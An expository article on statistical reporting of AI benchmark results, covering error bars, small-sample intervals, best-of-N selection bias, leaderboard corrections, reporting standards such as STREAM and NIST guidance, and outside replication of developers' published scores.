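Averages are better for comparing versions of a model because they use every result. A count of broken scenarios can change when a single attempt out of 200 succeeds, as it did in Anthropic's coding test. Averages can also show what typical users experience, but only if the test resembles what those users do. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its hardest conversations don't represent normal traffic, because it built the test from cases its models handled badly. Those averages can show whether a new version handles hard cases better, but not how often an ordinary user will get an unsafe answer.

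An average also helps predict the damage from an attack that reaches many agents. If 100,000 agents each read the same malicious web page once and the attack works 0.1% of the time, it should compromise about 100 of them. The success rate is tiny, but the attacker doesn't need to compromise any particular agent.

Claims about resistance to a determined attacker should be based on the success rate over many attempts, in the worst category and with the safeguards that real users will have. Anthropic argues that its tests are deliberately generous to attackers, who in practice usually don't know the target system in detail and risk detection if they keep trying. That is a fair reason not to read "8 of 40 scenarios" as a forecast, but a weaker reason to rely on the single-attempt rate, because a system can face a hundred attempts even if each of a hundred attackers tries only once.

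For rare and severe harms, neither kind of figure may be enough. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent trials with no failures. Kaur concludes that if a category of harm is too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect, developers should have to support their safety claims with other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

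## Reporting the whole distribution

The first section summarized eight runs of one model in six ways, all correct, with results from 50 to 77. A developer that publishes the spread of its results as well as a summary lets readers find the figure that answers their own question. This practice, called distributional reporting, ranges from adding an error bar to releasing every score.

### Error bars

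Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error is how far the score would typically move if the sample had been different. For *n* items marked right or wrong, with an average score of *p*, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A model that gets 60% of 500 items right has a standard error of 2.2 points. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 55.7% to 64.3%. The calculation needs only one run, so a developer can add the interval to almost any published score without running the model again. Readers can't use it to judge whether the items resemble the work they care about.

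The formula assumes that the items are independent, but many tests ask several questions about the same passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get them all wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*_i − *s̄*)(*s*_j − *s̄*)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same cluster, *s*_i and *s*_j are their scores, and *s̄* is the average score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, an Anthropic model's ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and its clustered standard error was 1.34 points. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

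When two models take the same items, the best comparison uses the difference between their scores on each item. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If *r* is the correlation between their item scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two models score 65% and 60% on the same 500 items. If a reader has only those totals, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point lead runs from −1 to 11. If the reader also has item-by-item results, and the two models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.8 to 9.2 and the lead is statistically significant.

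Miller also shows how to calculate the number of items a test needs. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, an evaluator needs about 969 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference. Many newer tests are far smaller. MLE-bench, for example, tests models on 75 machine learning competitions.

### Nineteen right out of twenty

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies a bell-curve approximation in large samples. On small tests, this interval is often too narrow. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and checked how often the intervals contained them. With 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals based on clustered standard errors were also too narrow on small tests.

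They recommend two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, which an earlier section used for Claude Mythos Preview's ten attempts:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The other is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and after *c* right answers out of *n* it takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *n* − *c*) distribution.

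| Method | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

For 19 right answers, the usual method gives an upper limit above 100% and a lower limit 9 points higher than the one from Wilson's method. For a perfect score, the usual method gives no uncertainty.

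Bowyer's simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. But in further tests with other distributions, it generally did no worse than the usual method. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual interval works for tests with thousands of items, so they and Miller mostly disagree about small tests. Bowyer and colleagues argue that, in practice, nobody knows in advance how many items are enough, and the alternatives are just as easy to calculate.

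### The share of runs above each score

An interval describes uncertainty about the average, but a reader may want to know how often the model does badly. A performance profile shows this. The height of its curve at a threshold τ is

F(τ) = number of results above τ / total number of results

The table compares the eight runs with those of two other models. The rival from the first section scored between 64 and 66 every time. The third model, which is new here, scored 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 70 and 77.

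| Threshold | First model | Rival | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 100% | 25% |
| 55 | 62.5% | 100% | 25% |
| 60 | 37.5% | 100% | 25% |
| 68 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 75 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first and third models have the same top-quartile mean, 73.5, because their best two runs are identical. But someone who needs a score above 50 would get it in seven of eight runs from one model and only two of eight from the other. Reporting the bottom quartile instead would hide the fact that the first model reached 77.

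A reader can calculate every summary in the first section, including the interquartile mean, from the full curve. For scores from 0 to 100, the mean is the area under the curve. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* uses the term stochastic dominance when one model's curve is above another's everywhere. In that case, the choice of quartile can't reverse the ranking. The first model's curve is never below the third's, but it crosses the rival's, so whether the first model or the rival is better depends on the score a user needs.

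For a test with several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend putting the scores on a common scale and plotting one profile for all runs on all tasks. This shows how common low scores are but not which tasks they come from. The curve is also less reliable when there are fewer runs. For example, three of the eight runs scored above 60, and the Wilson interval for that share is 14% to 69%.

### Resampling within each task

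There is no simple formula for the uncertainty of a profile or an interquartile mean. Evaluators can estimate it with the bootstrap, which treats the observed results as if they were the whole population. For a test with several tasks, Agarwal's group resample within each task:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as it had, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
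2. Calculate the summary from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers.

Suppose a model scores 88, 90 and 92 on an easy task and 8, 10 and 12 on a hard one, for a mean of 50. Resampling within each task gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. Resampling from all six scores pooled together gives about 16 points, because some draws contain mostly easy results and others mostly hard ones. The smaller figure is right for a claim about these two tasks, since a repeat of the test would use the same mix. A claim about other tasks of the same kind must also account for variation between tasks, and two tasks are far too few to estimate it.

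Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow when there are few runs. For a mean over *n* runs, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*), or 18% with three runs. In the eight-run example, the bootstrap interval is about 12 points wide, compared with 16 in the first section. Agarwal's group found the same problem with three runs, and Bowyer's group found it on small tests.

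### The best score as a curve

A developer that tries many training set-ups and publishes the best has results for all of them. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, use these to show how the best score depends on the size of the search. If the developer chose its configurations independently and at random, the expected best of *n* is

Σ *v* × [P(V ≤ *v*)^*n* − P(V < *v*)^*n*], summed over the observed scores *v*

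where P is the share of observed results at or below, or strictly below, *v*. This needs no extra experiments, only the scores of the configurations that lost.

Suppose the eight scores from the first section came from eight configurations rather than eight runs of one model. With *n* = 2, the top score, 77, has a weight of 1 − (7/8)², or 23%, and the expected best score is 64.9.

| Configurations tried | Dodge's estimate | Unbiased estimate |
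|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| 8 | 73.7 | 77.0 |

A reader can now see that someone with the budget for one configuration should expect 60, not 77.

The second column is lower because Dodge's formula draws with replacement, so eight draws miss the 77 about a third of the time. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased, found that it tends to be too low and derived an unbiased alternative. The last column averages the best score over every group of *n* configurations from the eight, which is the same idea as the unbiased formula for pass@k.

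The curve can change which method looks better. Dodge's group tried 50 configurations of each of two methods for judging a sentence's sentiment. Logistic regression, the older and simpler method, had the higher expected score for searches of up to about ten configurations, while a neural network did better in larger searches. The best scores alone would have shown only the neural network's advantage.

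Both estimates fail if the developer used early results to choose later configurations, because the draws are no longer independent. Neither can extend the curve beyond the number of configurations tried.

### Many prompts, few answers each

Testing every prompt on every item is expensive. A test with 100 prompts and 500 items needs 50,000 answers. PromptEval, the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), collects only a small share of these and estimates the rest. In its basic form, it assumes that the chance of a right answer is

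logistic(quality of the prompt − difficulty of the item)

Each answer helps PromptEval estimate one prompt's quality and one item's difficulty. PromptEval can then use these estimates to predict the missing answers, score each prompt and report the median score, the 10th percentile or any other quantile.

On several popular benchmarks, this produced accurate estimates for hundreds of prompts using only as many answers as it takes to fully test two to four. In the example above, fully testing three prompts takes 1,500 answers, which is 15 per prompt when spread across all the prompts. Fifteen answers alone would provide little information about a prompt, but the shared estimates of item difficulty make them more informative.

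This makes it practical to publish a median over prompts, but someone still has to choose the prompts, and a developer could raise its model's median by leaving out wordings the model handles badly. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen reduced this risk by having three language models write the instructions, though instructions from a different source could have given a different median.

### Correcting a winner's score

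A reader who has only a ranking may want to know how much of the winner's score is luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this with a bootstrap over items. They draw a smaller test from the original one, rank all the models again and record how far the new winner's score exceeds the same model's score on the full test. The estimated selection effect is the average excess over thousands of draws, scaled down to match the size of the full test.

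The smaller draw matters because the observed gap between two equally good models is partly due to chance, and a full-size bootstrap would treat it as real. With a smaller draw, chance variation is larger relative to that gap, so closely matched models change rank about as often as they should.

On a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, the method lowers the score of the two joint leaders by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. A robustness check put the correction nearer 1.2 points. The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a test of only 50 items.

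To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each test and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. But the method needs item-by-item results for every model on the leaderboard, and it corrects only for luck in which items were drawn. If a company privately tested 27 variants and submitted one, the other 26 aren't in the data.

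*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses selection inside a company. In its method, a developer finishes searching for good prompts, freezes a shortlist and takes a fresh set of items. It repeatedly splits these items into two halves, using one to weight the prompts and the other to score them, then averages the scores. Each item is used for both weighting and scoring, but never for both in the same split.

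In tests with eleven open models, picking the best prompt and reporting its score on the same items gave figures 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. Not all of this gap was luck, because the reference value comes from a rule that gives good prompts little extra weight. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average, which a good prompt should beat. Choosing a single winner on one half of the items and scoring it on the other half gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, reusing the items added only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

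Selection can also affect a ranking through the choice of benchmarks. A model that is good at coding gains from a list with four similar coding tests. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, use the benchmarks' descriptions to find near-duplicates, and weight each benchmark by

1 / (sum of its similarities to all benchmarks on the list, including itself)

Four identical tests with no close neighbours therefore each get a quarter of the usual weight. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with this weighting, compared with 1.95 when all benchmarks counted equally. The weighting barely changed how well the ranking predicted results on other benchmarks, so its main use is to make padding a list of benchmarks less rewarding. It also can't replace missing scores. The study covers 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations,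 but only about 10% of the possible combinations have scores, and developers decided which ones to publish.

### What a correction needs

Suppose a company publishes a best score of 77, and outsiders know that its variants' scores have a standard deviation of 9.5. If the company tried two independent variants, the best-of-N formula gives a typical score of about 72. If it tried fifty, the typical score is about 56. Outsiders can't make a fixed correction without knowing the number of variants and the correlation between them, so Yang and Chen offer their sensitivity curve instead.

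A developer that wants others to be able to check its headline figure should publish:

- how many variants, configurations, prompts and runs it tried, including those it abandoned
- the score of each one
- the rule it used to choose the published result, and when it set that rule
- which items it used for choosing and which for reporting
- the item-by-item results, including any it excluded

If the developer used each variant's scores to design the next one, even all this may not be enough, and the developer should retest the chosen variant on new items.

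### When repeated runs cost too much

Repeated runs can be expensive. Epoch AI's single benchmark run on 68 open mathematics problems cost about $20,000, so eight runs would have cost about $160,000. A few runs may also give only a rough estimate. If the scores had a standard deviation of 9.5 points, the 95% confidence interval around the mean of three runs would extend nearly 24 points on either side.

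If more items are available, an evaluator with a fixed budget usually learns more about the average from new items than from repeats. Let V be the variance in difficulty between items and σ² the average variance between answers to the same item. Miller shows that with *K* answers to each of *n* items, the variance of the score is

(V + σ²/*K*) / *n*

For a fixed total of *n* × *K* answers, the standard error is lowest when *K* is 1. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, V is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Four hundred answers then give a standard error of 2.5 points if each is to a different item, and 3.5 points if the model answers 100 items four times each.

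Repeating questions helps when no more are available. With 198 questions and similar assumptions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeats are also the only way to measure reliability, including pass^k, so a developer that can't run them shouldn't claim its model is reliable.

The cost objection doesn't apply to most of what developers leave out. The standard error over items needs only one run, Dodge's curve uses experiments the developer has already run, and counting variants and exclusions requires no extra runs. A developer that can afford only one run can still report that it did only one.

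### A results statement

Suppose the eight runs were on a test of 100 items, and the developer had chosen the model from three variants. Its statement could read:

> **The model's mean score was 60% over eight runs (95% interval 52% to 68%).** The runs scored 48, 52, 55, 57, 59, 62, 70 and 77%, a range of 29 points. We excluded none of them, although a software tool crashed during the runs that scored 48%, 52% and 77%. Without those three, the mean is 60.6%. We tried three variants, chose this one using separate items, and fixed the prompt and settings before these runs. The interval covers variation between runs on these 100 items, but not how the model would do on other items.

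Readers can also spot a problem from the list of scores. If luck affected each item independently, the standard deviation between runs on 100 items would be at most about 5 points. It is 9.5, so something almost certainly affected whole runs. Excluding the three crashed runs lowers it to 5.9, so the crashes are a likely cause.

The statement starts with the mean, so readers who want only one number, as developers may object they do, can stop there. News reports and sales pages will often drop the interval, which is a good reason to lead with the mean rather than the best run. A chart with room for only a short label can print "60% (52–68, 8 runs)".

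## What reporting standards require

Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have published several documents on what evaluators should disclose alongside a score. Most are voluntary. One way to judge how much they help is to ask whether a developer could follow one fully and still present its best run as typical, choose a flattering quartile, or pool its results until the figure means little.

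### The runs behind a STREAM report

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It applies to the model reports, or system cards, that developers publish with new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting a stricter version.

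At minimum, a report must give the most appropriate summary statistics and a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. For full credit, it must also justify its choice of statistics and give the number of runs. A plot of all the results is "encouraged, but not necessary."

McCaslin's group expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases, but a report can comply by giving only the mean. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the mean makes a model look safer than the maximum would. Readers can then estimate the maximum with the best-of-N formula only if they know the number of runs. With a mean of 60 and an interval from 52 to 68, the expected best score is about 73.5 for eight runs and about 92 for twenty, because the same interval from more runs implies more widely spread scores.

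The wording also leaves a loophole, because full credit requires the number of runs "included for the statistics reported", which doesn't clearly cover runs the developer left out. Suppose a developer does 24 runs with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 9.5, then reports only the lowest eight. Their mean would be about 50, with an interval of roughly 46 to 54. The model would look less capable and more consistent than it is, and the developer could truthfully write that its statistics are based on eight runs.

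STREAM is better at exposing other kinds of selection. It covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, but similar rules for other tests would have helped in several of the disputes described earlier:

- A report must state which versions of the model the developer tested and whether any was identical to the released one. This would have shown that Meta's high-ranking Maverick was not the model people could download.
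- It must describe how the developer generated the answers, including any best-of-N method. Google would have had to mention Gemini's 32 attempts.
- It must give the number and qualifications of the people in a human comparison. OpenAI would have had to explain who the "test takers" were when it placed GPT-4 in their top 10%.

Pooling is a bigger gap because no criterion requires developers to report results by category. A developer could still report a single average across dangerous and harmless categories.

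### An interval around a selected score

Canada's industry department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as the country's contribution to a series on good practice by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The paper recommends that evaluators state a test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. It also proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals." In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%.

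This is sound advice, but an interval doesn't correct for selection. If the eight runs were on a test of 100 items, a developer could report the best one as 77%, with an interval from 68% to 84%. The interval would be correctly calculated for that run but would exclude the model's average of 60%. ISED doesn't recommend disclosing the number of runs, the variants tried or the results left out, so a developer could comply without telling readers that the result was the best of eight.

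*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping clear records of "which settings were tried, which were discarded" and why the evaluator chose the final ones. It also recommends running several trials per item and naming the method used to combine them, such as pass@k or a mean. If an ability has several components, evaluators should generally measure them separately, which would make an uninformative pooled figure easier to spot.

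The guidance also recommends dividing a test's items into three sets. Evaluators use a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This keeps tuning and reporting on separate data but makes the final score less precise. For a model that scores 60% on a 500-item test, the margin of error is about 4 points if all the items count towards the final score and about 10 if only 100 do. The guidance treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and evaluators can reserve a bigger share of a large test for the final score.

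Most of these recommendations concern what evaluators should record, not what they should publish. Evaluators should keep full logs and label each run as debugging, development or final. An auditor with the logs could then find a discarded run, but someone who reads only the published report might not. The guidance is written mainly for outside evaluators and does not cover tests of AI agents.

The table compares these three documents. "Requires" means that a report needs the item to comply, although STREAM itself is voluntary.

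| | Number of runs | Variants tried | Attempts per item | Spread or interval | Results by category | Exclusions | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Requires for full credit | Requires versions tested | Requires | Requires | Silent | Requires for full credit (items) | Silent |
| Network guidance | Recommends | Recommends (settings) | Recommends | Recommends | Recommends | Silent | Silent |
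| Canadian statement | Silent | Silent | Recommends | Recommends | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Some of these entries credit a standard with more than it states. STREAM's rule on exclusions covers items left out of a test, but not discarded runs. The Canadian statement recommends explaining how a score is calculated, which should reveal the number of attempts per item, but it doesn't mention attempts.

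### NIST's guidance and the EU Code

The US standards institute NIST has addressed evaluation methods in two documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of the first, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's guidance draws heavily on the draft and still linked to it in July. The NIST centre responsible for the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

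NIST published the second document, AI 800-3, in February 2026. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Miller's error bars, for example, concern accuracy on the wider population. NIST demonstrates statistical models for estimating both kinds of accuracy, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

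Readers who know which kind of accuracy a developer means are less likely to overinterpret a small lead. But if the developer supplies only its best run, the estimates from the statistical models will be based on a biased selection of results, however careful the analysis.

A third NIST document, released as a draft in July 2026 and open for comment until 16 September, offers templates for public documentation of AI systems. Adoption is voluntary, but a developer must meet the requirements marked "shall" before it can claim to conform. A developer that claims conformity but omits a required item is making a false statement.

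The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that a result reflects what the test was meant to measure and not a flaw in the test. External validity means the result holds in real conditions.

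Reproducibility is the most useful of the three against selective reporting, because repeating a test seldom reproduces a lucky run. But a repeat won't expose a flattering quartile or an uninformative pooled figure, because the same calculation on new runs will give a similar result. The network's one-sentence summary is also too general to show which details a developer has to report, so the Code isn't in the table.

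### Random samples and chosen examples

A regulator that wants to check a summary can require a sample of the test's inputs and the model's outputs. How the sample is chosen matters more than its size. Suppose a model gives a dangerously detailed answer to 20% of the questions in a test. A developer that chooses its own examples can always find five harmless ones. If the examples are random, the chance that all five are harmless is

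0.8^5 = 33%

With twenty random examples, the chance falls to about 1%. Random examples also let the regulator estimate how common dangerous answers are, because on average a random sample contains the same share of them as the full test. Chosen examples don't allow this estimate, even if there are many of them.

A developer could defeat this by drawing random samples until it gets one it likes. In this example, it would need about three draws on average to get five harmless answers. The regulator should therefore make the draw itself, or have the developer commit to a random seed beforehand. The sample must also cover every run, because twenty random answers from the best run only show what that run was like.

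None of the three documents in the table requires or recommends publishing random samples. STREAM requires at least one example question with an answer and, for full credit, a statement of whether it is representative. The example helps readers understand what a test involves, but they have to trust the developer's judgement about whether it is representative.

### What developers disclosed in 2025

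*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most of the tests in them, two of the researchers independently graded each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

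| Report | Criteria at least partially satisfied, for its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Quality also varied within a report. The o3 report met only 8 of 22 criteria, fully or partially, for another of its tests.

When each criterion was judged by the report that handled it best, the three reports at least partially satisfied 16 of 23 criteria and fully satisfied 8, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, but it left out the human scores that the other two included. No report even partially satisfied the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing in full how the developer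 got the best performance from the model, and stating what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

The virology test also shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this potentially dangerous skill. This doesn't look like concealment, because OpenAI disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. STREAM now requires developers to explain departures from a test's recommended method for full credit.

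The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so these grades don't show that any company ignored it. All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they are knowledgeable but not neutral judges of whether its criteria matter. Because they chose unusually detailed reports, the average developer probably disclosed less.

### A hundred thousand scores without their settings

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of public evaluation results in general. It presents a system that collects scores from existing databases and displays them with whatever context is available. The system covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

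The cards organise each result in five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite (if there is one), a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. In one example, a claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH actually refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Organising results this way is good for exposing uninformative pooled figures, provided that someone has published the separate results.

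Ghosh and colleagues found that little of this context was available:

- 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.
- When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' records contained the settings 16.6% of the time and the developers' 0.0% of the time.
- 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had a score from only one party.
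- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The third finding matters most for selective reporting. If only one party has published a score, outsiders have nothing to compare it with and can't tell whether repeating the evaluation would give a lower one.

The other figures need more caution. A database can lack a setting that the developer published, for example if a volunteer copied the score from an announcement without checking the full report for settings. The 0.0% is so extreme that it may partly reflect how the records were compiled. The 51.9% comes from the small minority of results that several organisations had reported, and the differences could be due to different prompts or software rather than selection.

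Even a complete card wouldn't necessarily reveal that a result came from the best run. Ghosh's group describe their system as "a permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist", and nobody has to fill in every field. They also leave decisions made before and during a test to other records, such as preregistrations. A developer could therefore report every setting for its best variant without mentioning the other 26.

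### Hazardous details and trade secrets

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A question about enhancing a virus could help someone do it, and a detailed account of a successful jailbreak shows others how to repeat it. Developers may also want to keep their training methods from competitors. If a benchmark's questions are published, later models may be trained on them and score well without being more capable.

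STREAM lets developers redact parts of an example question, or withhold sensitive details and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. Developers who withhold details don't lose credit if their report confirms that they did this and the third party attests to the withheld information. ISED similarly lets the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the tested system receive different levels of detail.

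Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the questions themselves, but a weak one for omitting most of what would expose selection. The number of runs, the spread of the scores and the number of excluded items can't help anyone build a weapon. A developer could even publish which items a model got right, identified only by number. The number of variants is more commercially sensitive, because a rival might learn something from it about how the developer trains its models, but the developer could still give it to a regulator in confidence.

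Confidential disclosure helps the public only if the third party says what it checked. "An independent institute reviewed our evaluation" could mean that the institute read a draft of the report. A statement that the institute saw all 24 runs and confirmed their mean would be much more useful and would reveal nothing hazardous.

### Complete answers without candour

McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions with specific ones to try to keep developers from merely filling in boxes, which is another objection critics can raise to checklists. A developer can more easily give a paragraph of generalities in answer to "Does it describe how the test was developed?" than to a question about whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They also provide a three-page template and sample answers to reduce the work for teams rushing to finish a report before a launch.

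The sample answers show that mistakes are easy to make even without a deadline. An invented model's score of 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, is said to come from ten runs in one place and five in another.

Specific questions make it harder to be evasive, but they don't ensure that the answers are true or the test is good. McCaslin's group acknowledge that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can still meet their standard if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming, and favours flexible templates. But a developer that can choose which fields are relevant can leave out one that would reflect badly on it.

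STREAM's strongest protection against selective reporting is its requirement that a report state which results would have led to a different conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer had registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that has told a government institute "a score above 60% means further testing" can't easily decide afterwards that 65% is reassuring. It could still rerun the test until it gets a score of 60% or below, unless it also registered the number of runs and the rule for combining them.

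## Checks that do not depend on the developer

Reporting standards rely on developers to keep honest records and fill in the forms truthfully. Outsiders can also check a figure themselves or hold a developer to rules it didn't write. So far, such checks have been more reassuring for some kinds of figures than for others.

### How often outsiders find inflated figures

Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

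| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by the standard error of its own score. None of the eight was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

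Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The seven scores that developers did publish average 1.1 points above Epoch's. If Epoch's standard errors are right, the 95% interval for that average runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. The comparison therefore rules out large inflation across these developers, but not inflation of a point or two.

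The test was also lenient towards each developer. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points before the difference became significant. Those standard errors are at or somewhat below what the usual formula gives for a random sample of 198 questions, so they seem to allow for luck in which questions are on the test. Both sides used the same questions, so that kind of luck can't explain a gap between them. (Epoch also treated the published scores as exact, which is an error in the other direction.)

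Repeating a test can't show why a developer chose to report it, or whether the developer picked the model variant that happened to suit the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Llama 4 Maverick's published score on that test is within 3 points of Epoch's, but nobody could have told from this that its Chatbot Arena ranking belonged to a different version of the model.

Correct numbers can also mislead readers. In *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan examined 423 studies from 2023 for spin, meaning presentation that makes a medical AI tool look more beneficial than it is. In 56% of the studies, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results. In 24%, the researchers made recommendations for clinical practice without validating the tool on outside data in the same study.

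These figures involve some judgement, because one reviewer did the coding and a second checked only the uncertain cases. Yuan and Tan also counted words like "might" as subtle exaggeration, although "might" usually weakens a claim. The 56% is more convincing, but it measures emphasis, not whether the results would replicate.

Understating a model's starting score also makes an improvement look larger. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. In most of them, the score reported for the original model was well below the score in its official release or in standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored worse than the original model did in a proper test.

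One of the seven papers reported that rewards given at random raised a small Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from about 49% to about 70%. Chandak's group used a starting score of 64.3% from another study, which would cut the gain to about 6 points.

A reader commenting on *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, the group's post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a better test set-up might add 15 points to the trained model as well, which would leave the gain at about 21 points. The group agreed that retesting every model would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew, the trained models from the papers hadn't been released. The reader ultimately held that the papers provide too little evidence for their conclusions, which is about as much as a comparison of published numbers can establish.

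Weak baselines are a problem in other fields too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claim machine learning solves certain physics equations faster than conventional methods. Sixty of them understated how well the conventional methods perform.

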